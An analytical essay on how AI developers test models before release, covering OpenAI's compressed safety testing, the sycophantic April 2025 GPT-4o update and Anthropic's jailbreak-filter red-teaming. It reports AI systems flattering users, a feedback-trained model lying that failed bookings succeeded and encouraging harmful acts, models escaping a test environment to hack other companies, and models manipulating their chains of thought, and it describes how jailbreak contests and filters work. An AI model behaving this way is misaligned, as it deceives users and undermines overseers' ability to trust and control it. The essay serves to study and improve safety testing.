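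The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also cautioned Microsoft against launching a chatbot on the unreleased model too early. Madhyamam, an Indian news site, relays a New Yorker claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board, and confirmed this after first denying it. Microsoft has said the board reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the Indian test or concerned a different release.

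Mehdi played down the bad conversations as "literally a handful" among what were by then a million testers. But most of those people were searching the web and had no reason to ask 15 questions in a row, so the relevant rate is the share of long conversations that went wrong, which Microsoft didn't give. Its headline figure, that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were a thumbs-up, is also almost useless for measuring a failure that appeared only in long chats.

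Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, but he still thought Microsoft had released the product irresponsibly. In the published cases, the harm was mild. People were insulted or unsettled, and many of them were journalists who understood what they were using.

### From months to days

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 lists this sort of competition, a race between developers with falling safety standards, as a risk of releasing the model and a reason for the six months of preparation. OpenAI also hired forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the danger, but it released the model anyway.

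By May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the schedule was much tighter. Windows Central cites a report that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and quotes an insider who said "We basically failed at the process". In an article carried by the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said that the company's leaders knew time would be short and had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. By the same account, the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Having a fallback version is a sensible precaution because it makes a launch easier to stop, but it still depends on the tests finding the problem in the time available.

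In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's safety testers were getting days instead of months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

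The contrast is real, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Six months was the length of OpenAI's whole safety project for GPT-4, including the retraining. Each outside expert worked on it for at most 40 hours. In principle, a tester of a later model could work as many hours in a few days as White or Pakzad did over several months.

But 40 hours of testing in one week are less useful than 40 hours spread over several months. Röttger could report a problem, wait for the fix and try again. Others had time to read, think of new attacks and connect the model to other software. Windows Central cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests who said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them. Perhaps the testers needed that long to learn how to work with the model, or perhaps nobody tried the right thing until then.

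The Financial Times also raised two complaints about which models OpenAI was testing. One concerns tests in which a model is retrained on specialist material to see how useful it could be for misuse, such as developing a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's summary of the reporting. If so, OpenAI lacked these results for its more capable models, where they mattered most.

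The other complaint is that testers often got "checkpoints", versions of a model that the developer was still working on. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, which may well be true of those models. But the practice wasn't new in 2025. ARC had also worked with earlier versions, and in that case OpenAI itself had listed differences that mattered.

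### OpenAI's reply, and the clause about rivals

OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, explains that the company needed tests that could keep up because advances in training had let it build better models more often.

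Under the framework, every new frontier model goes through automated evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also promises periodic deep dives to check that the automated evaluations still measure the right things. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expert time if the evaluations are good at detecting danger. But OpenAI can release a model without having human attackers look for dangers that the evaluations don't cover. The company's later method of replaying real conversations fills part of that gap.

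The company acknowledges that any single round of capability testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to get useful work out of a model after its release. That is a good reason to keep testing released models and not to take much comfort from a clean result after a few days of testing.

The framework's clause about competitors' risky releases lets OpenAI lower its own requirements only under narrow conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor's system has "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, and lacks comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The clause is about safeguards and doesn't mention shorter tests.

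The last condition is weak if a competitor releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. Nearly everything then depends on OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk won't rise much. OpenAI would make that judgement under commercial pressure and, if the reports are right, based on shorter tests.

### A pause in 2026, and what outside testers get

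OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company did this because its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies in July, and because of preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

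The risk rating contributed to the pause, though it wasn't the only cause. Under the framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some training and evaluations for Astra continue under stricter security, while many others waited.

The pause also ran against the trend elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy in February, reasoning that the world may be less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones continue.

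OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, attack them with red teams and extend its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This didn't necessarily give anyone more time to attack Astra itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and was rolling it out to users by early September. Testing had already begun by 7 August, so those four weeks don't show its full length.

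Outside testers now get deeper access than ARC had in 2023. In terms it published in November 2025, OpenAI describes giving some of them versions of GPT-5 with fewer safety measures, and others the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Reading this can reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. But access to chains of thought may be becoming less useful. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that its ability to rely on them was "progressively diminishing", because newer models can manipulate them or complete complicated tasks without writing one.

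Testers must also sign confidentiality agreements and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from the work. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of any model that isn't yet public. A tester who finds something alarming a week before launch therefore needs OpenAI's permission to warn anyone else. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical assessments have appeared with its approval. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, and the payment never depends on the result.

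Neither the excerpts nor the August 2026 announcement sets a minimum period for testing, so even a tester with excellent access can run out of time. In the announcement, OpenAI says only that it intends to involve external organisations in its new safeguards.

### Less time, but fewer flaws?

Testers almost certainly had less calendar time to test o3 than GPT-4. The evidence is mostly anonymous, but eight sources are a fair number, and in its published replies OpenAI defended the quality of the tests without disputing their length.

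It is much harder to tell whether testers found fewer flaws. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives examples and failure rates but no count of separate flaws, and the complaints in 2025 were about time and resources. Even a count would be ambiguous, because a low number could mean that the model was safer or that testers spent less time searching.

A simple model shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that a team has the same chance of finding a given flaw on each day of testing, and that finding it takes T days on average. The chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/T). Compare a flaw that takes two days on average with one that takes 60:

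| Average time to find the flaw | Chance within one week | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 97% | practically certain |
| 60 days | 11% | 95% |

If a model has 90 flaws that are quick to find and 10 that are slow to find, a week of testing finds about 88 of the 100, and six months finds 99 or 100. The week of testing finds only about one of the ten slow flaws, while six months finds nine or ten. A company that looked at the total might reasonably think it had struck a good balance, because cutting the time by 96% loses only about 11% of the findings. The capabilities that emerged two months into the GPT-4 tests sound like slow flaws.

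Automation could make up much of the difference. If it made the search ten times faster, each slow flaw would take six days to find on average, and testers would find about 69% of them in a week. That assumes the automated tests cover the conditions that trigger the flaws. Anyone who tried a long conversation with Bing would probably have found its flaw quickly, but extra months of testing with short conversations wouldn't have revealed it.

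## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: when user approval outweighed testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update before the launch, so more testing time wouldn't have been enough to stop it.

In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account of the training, the checks and the decision to launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

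### The checks before launch

Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. In April 2025, engineers built many candidates and picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then tested those with some users, and the clear winner was a version that employees called HH.

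| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Only at the company's discretion | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Only at the company's discretion | Slightly off, according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Passed |
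| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Only at the company's discretion | Users liked it |

OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and products with risky new features. Red teams tested resistance to known harms and looked for new ones. Frontier models also underwent checks for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A supposedly subtle change to an existing model's personality didn't obviously qualify for any of these tests, so the strictest ones largely missed the danger to users who hadn't asked for anything forbidden.

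None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

### How ratings could tip the balance

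OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.2 points lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, while the thumbs reward is 0.3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total advantage of flattery is

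0.3w − 0.2(1 − w).

Training favours frankness as long as flattery's advantage is negative, which holds until w reaches 0.4. With the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.25, flattery loses by 0.075 points. If an unrelated change shrinks the main reward's penalty for flattery from 0.2 to 0.08, flattery still loses by 0.08 without the thumbs reward. But with both changes, flattery's advantage is 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.015, so it wins, even though a team that tested each change separately would have approved both.

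The thumbs reward may also have been less new than the longer account suggests. The first notice describes ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attribute much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers, a comparison ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. In a passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli, they add that early versions trained heavily on such choices had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that's right, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o to win approval well before April.

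### The decision

According to OpenAI, hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more critical account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

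Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but didn't record it in the test results. However, if the employees are right, the testers had identified the flaw, and calling their warning merely subjective is misleading.

The decision was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. We don't know how often these testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If they disliked half of all updates, a company that always followed their advice would release far fewer. But instead of launching immediately or cancelling, OpenAI could have spent a day or two turning the complaint into a test. It could have written a hundred bad business ideas and compared HH's responses with the previous version's. After the launch, a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A flaw that appeared in response to a joke would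 probably have appeared in a hundred deliberate attempts. Since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, a short delay would have done little harm.

So the case is poor evidence that only mass use can reveal this sort of flaw, because trial users had also seen the flattery and responded favorably to it.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users started complaining almost immediately. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it removed much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. It started the full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and might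 not reach paying users until later that day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though some won't have opened it during those five days. OpenAI had expanded the update from a small trial to all users in about a day. A slower rollout would have helped. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, 25 million weekly users would have had the new version, surely enough to produce complaints about such a conspicuous problem.

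The rollback also fixed less than it appeared to. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved maths, science and coding. This exposes a weakness of A/B tests, which compare a new version only with the current one. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last, every test can look acceptable while the product becomes much more flattering over time.

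### Reward, vote and alarm

OpenAI used its users' reactions to reward the model during training, to help decide whether to launch the update, and to detect problems after the launch. The first two uses helped cause the failure, and the third revealed it.

The A/B test was a weak check on the training reward because both relied on similar judgements. Training pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the A/B test measured, among other things, how highly users rated its answers. If people tend to overrate flattery, that bias affects both the training and the test, so a win in the test mostly confirms that training raised user ratings.

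The test's other measures had a similar problem. Users of HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which OpenAI treats as a sign that the product is useful. But when its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may just use chatbots more, but either way, more frequent visits aren't good evidence that an update helps people.

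Unlike a single rating, a single convincing complaint is enough to make someone investigate. When someone posts an absurd answer, a product manager can read it and try the same question. The people who complained could also judge ChatGPT's behaviour as a whole, while a thumbs-up rates one answer and is often given within seconds of reading it.

But users can raise the alarm only if they realise that something is wrong. People who post a ridiculous compliment from ChatGPT know that it's ridiculous. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were warning signs, though the senders meant them as praise. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological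 distress.

This group is so small that it barely affects averages. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. (The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their condition.) An A/B test with a million users would include about 700 such people, and some of them might be among its most enthusiastic raters.

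### Experiments on training from feedback

Researchers had identified the danger before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small model that had ordinary safety training and used other language models to play the users.

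The model learned harmful behaviour after only a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave the model higher ratings when it encouraged drug use or violence, and it learned to do so. When the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2%, the model still learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

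The obvious remedies worked badly. Harmful behaviour remained in the therapy setting even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. When a second model filtered out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change. A company with such a model could see good A/B test ratings and good evaluation scores.

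Williams, Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what this training can do and not how often it happens. Meta's researchers have since supplied evidence from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn the heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They compared a baseline with two versions that gave hearts different weights, each on at least a million prompts from real users:

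| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last version had learned to steer conversations toward an end, sometimes by saying goodbye repeatedly, because people often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends. It would still have been approved for launch if the decision had been based on hearts. Han and colleagues noticed the problem because they also scored helpfulness and read the answers, and they recommend using predicted hearts to approve releases only alongside other checks. They were measuring cheerfulness more than sycophancy, but their model for predicting hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so a confident mistake in a warm tone could score well.

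Sometimes an A/B test catches this sort of problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained reward models, which predict people's preferences, and used them both to train new versions and to compare each with its predecessor. The twelfth version had an unusually high win rate of 70.7% on the reward model based on user traffic, but only 43.7% on the one based on internal conversations. In the A/B test, engagement fell by 2.9% on one of the two measures. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The A/B test caught the problem because it measured what people did, while training had optimised a prediction of what they would prefer. But it couldn't have caught a model that held people's attention by flattering them, since engagement was the goal.

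Other evidence suggests that people do not simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right.

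The collections differed most when users were wrong on moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever answer they like, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, a study that recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, it was 2.3 points against agreement. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings seem much closer to the Chatbot Arena votes, since users are rating answers to their own questions.

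Even a mild preference can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in an idealised case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If there are only two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(d/β), where d is how much more reward the flattering answer gets and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters choose flattery 55% of the time, the standard method makes d equal to ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that flattered in 10% of such cases before training would do so in 45% afterwards. Real training is messier, so the actual increase may differ.

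Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Tests with a blank memory could therefore underestimate the problem.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and publish known limitations with each update. In some cases, volunteers would try new versions early and give direct feedback.

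OpenAI published the sycophancy evaluations within about three months. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a score of 0.145, where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training and test scores, GPT-5 could have learned to satisfy the grader. This would repeat a problem with the April update, when user approval was both a training reward and evidence in favor of release.

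The results from real traffic are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as whether people liked the product.

An average can still hide the conversations where flattery matters most. According to a 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic used a classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

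OpenAI also extended its tests to emotional distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers an October 2025 update to the default model, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and introduces new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI published far less than this before the April update.

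Long conversations remained a problem. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, filed theirs in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to notice harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made meaningful improvements. As with Bing, tests for this kind of flaw have to run as long as the conversations in which it appears.

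The promise to let testers' impressions block a launch is the hardest to check from outside, because the public rarely hears about updates that companies decide not to release. Commercial pressure to favour popular versions didn't go away. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. OpenAI could do that safely if it kept its measurements of sycophancy and approval separate and let a bad sycophancy result overrule a good approval result.

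## Anthropic's jailbreak filters: invited testers compared with the public

ChatGPT's users ran into flattery without looking for it, but people search for jailbreaks on purpose, so red teams should be good at finding them. In 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic asked invited testers to attack its new jailbreak filters, then let anyone try. Only the public test produced a universal jailbreak that Anthropic counted. The two tests differed in too many ways, and produced too few successes, to show whether the public finds flaws that experts miss.

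### How the filters work

The two filters are called Constitutional Classifiers. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway through.

Training the classifiers starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Anthropic's shorter summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic varies these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by imitating known jailbreaks, and it has a model invent further attacks. It then trains the classifiers on all this material and on ordinary harmless queries, which teach them what to let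 through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a category to the list and generate new examples.

The filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even for these, Anthropic doesn't aim to stop every jailbreak or to keep people from learning single facts that are commonly available. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects an amateur to need correct answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The best invited tester had a 60% success rate at getting detailed help. An attacker with that chance on each step would get detailed help with all ten steps of a process only about 0.6% of the time. This reasoning is less reassuring about someone who already knows nine of the steps, because they need help with only one.

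### The two tests

For the first test, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including experienced red teamers, university researchers and newcomers. About 183 of them were active. They attacked a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

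The testers spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports, none of which Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated attacks. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs. The drop in successful attacks is impressive, but about 440 still succeeded. Because the test used a fixed list of attacks, it also couldn't measure what a person could achieve by studying the successful ones and improving on them.

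The second test was a public demo that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two had methods that weren't general enough. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

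The filters' five days of resistance are less impressive than they sound. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four people who got past them needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. At six or seven hours a day, 33 hours of work takes five days, so the filters may have lasted that long simply because nobody could work faster.

### Did the public find what the experts missed?

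If both groups were equally good and attacked the same system, and universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once per 3,700 hours on average, the invited testers would have had a chance of e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%, of finding none in 3,000 hours.

The hours are uncertain. "More than 3,000" is a cautious figure for the first test. Sharma and colleagues' average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The demo's 3,700 hours cover only people who passed at least one question. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours in total.

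The comparison also depends on what counts as a success. Anthropic credited nobody in the first test with getting passing answers to all the questions, but four participants did so in the demo. One of their jailbreaks also met Anthropic's definition of universal. The first test's zero is better compared with all four participants than with that one jailbreak.

| Successes counted in the demo | Demo hours | Chance of none in 3,000 hours | Chance of none in 4,720 hours |
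|---|---|---|---|
| One universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 44% | 28% |
| One universal jailbreak | 10,000 | 74% | 62% |
| Four people who passed every level | 3,700 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Four people who passed every level | 10,000 | 30% | 15% |

Luck is a plausible explanation if we count only the universal jailbreak, but a poor one if we count all four people and use the lower figure of 3,700 hours. The right figure probably lies between that and the higher one. The 3,700 hours leave out everyone who tried and made no progress, while the first test's total includes such people if they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

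The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. If even the fastest attacker needs 33 hours, three people who each give up after 11 hours add 33 hours to the total but barely raise the chance of success.

The public may have done better because of greater skill or luck, but the tests also differed in ways that could explain the result. The demo's filters were trained only on chemical weapons and were apparently the more practical kind, which block very little ordinary traffic. Such filters should be easier to get past than one that blocks 44% of it. The demo also had eight questions instead of ten, though their difficulty may matter more than their number. In the first test, over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

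The grading probably made the biggest difference. For most of the first test, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the demo, an automatic grader judged each answer immediately, as often as people liked. Those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback, which the first test's rules wouldn't have allowed. A real attacker would have no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader made the demo easier than a real attack.

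One report in the first test appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software around the filters and didn't count it. Excluding it makes sense for measuring the filters, but if it is counted, each test produced one universal jailbreak. Which component failed makes no difference to someone who wants the answers, and Anthropic's own safeguards report later described jailbreaks of this sort as legitimate vulnerabilities.

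The word "public" is misleading too. Only 2.4% of the demo's users passed even one question, and the safeguards report describes the successful ones as skilled red teamers. They weren't customers who found a flaw by accident. The demo was therefore closer to a red-team exercise open to anyone than to deployment. At most, it could show that a company fails to invite some talented attackers.

For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to give both groups the same version, questions, grader, time and prizes, and count everyone's hours the same way. It would also need many more successes. If one group's true rate of finding universal jailbreaks were twice the other's, the groups would have to find about 70 between them to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one per 3,700 hours, that would take around 250,000 hours. Counting partial successes,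 as Anthropic's researchers did in later tests, would take far fewer hours.

### Repairing the filters after an attack

Anthropic left the filters unchanged during the demo so that everyone attacked the same target. In a live product, it could retrain the filters when it found a flaw and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, so it would probably notice anyone who spent 33 hours attacking from one account.

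A few months before the demo, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had measured in *Rapid Response* how much a developer can learn from a handful of attacks. They showed the defender one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per type, and the researchers trained an input filter on them. Attacks of the same types became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions that the defender hadn't seen became more than 15 times less likely to. The average success rate across both groups of attacks was about 1.3% with the generated variations and 12% without them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

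Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its invited testers. It trained a filter on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new filter could take days. The filter was also worse for legitimate users, as false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

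This trial is more realistic than the one with six standard attacks, because its prompts came from people trying to win money. But they wrote those prompts against the old filter. Attackers who face the repaired filter will try something else when the old approach fails, so the twentyfold improvement is probably an upper limit on what a repair achieves against people who keep trying.

Peng and colleagues write that fast repair is enough only if the developer notices an attack, updates the system before many others use the same attack, and can tolerate the harm done in the meantime.

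Anthropic's case for releasing models behind these filters relies heavily on fixing flaws as they are found. The company expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It considers this acceptable because it thinks an amateur would need help for weeks or months and would lose access whenever Anthropic fixed a flaw. It admits that it isn't certain of this. An attacker might get a complete plan in a day and carry it out later without the model.

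Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, which gives some extra protection. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training, but none in biology, to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better. With only eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

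### The next versions

After the demo, Anthropic went back to invited testers, offering them up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of the filters (Anthropic, 2025). Later that month it deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 and moved the testers to the live system. Anthropic also credits government testers in the United States and Britain with finding blind spots that led to specific improvements. The company used an open test, a private test and deployment in turn to find weaknesses in the filters, and used the findings from each to improve them.

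*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four versions of the filters resisted attacks by paid testers. It counts a flaw as serious if one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. It then divides the number of serious flaws by the number of queries, because some versions were tested much more than others.

| Version | Queries by testers | Serious flaws | Flaws that worked on all eight questions |
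|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks found in the oldest version took testers an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates, and the only one found in the next version took 100 hours. Nobody found any in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the production version.

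That last result has the same weakness as the first test in 2024. If the production version were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of producing none. The serious flaws are slightly stronger evidence, because the old rate would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. The production version may well be the most secure of the four, but the tests don't establish this firmly, especially as Anthropic also changed some of the questions and raised the top reward.

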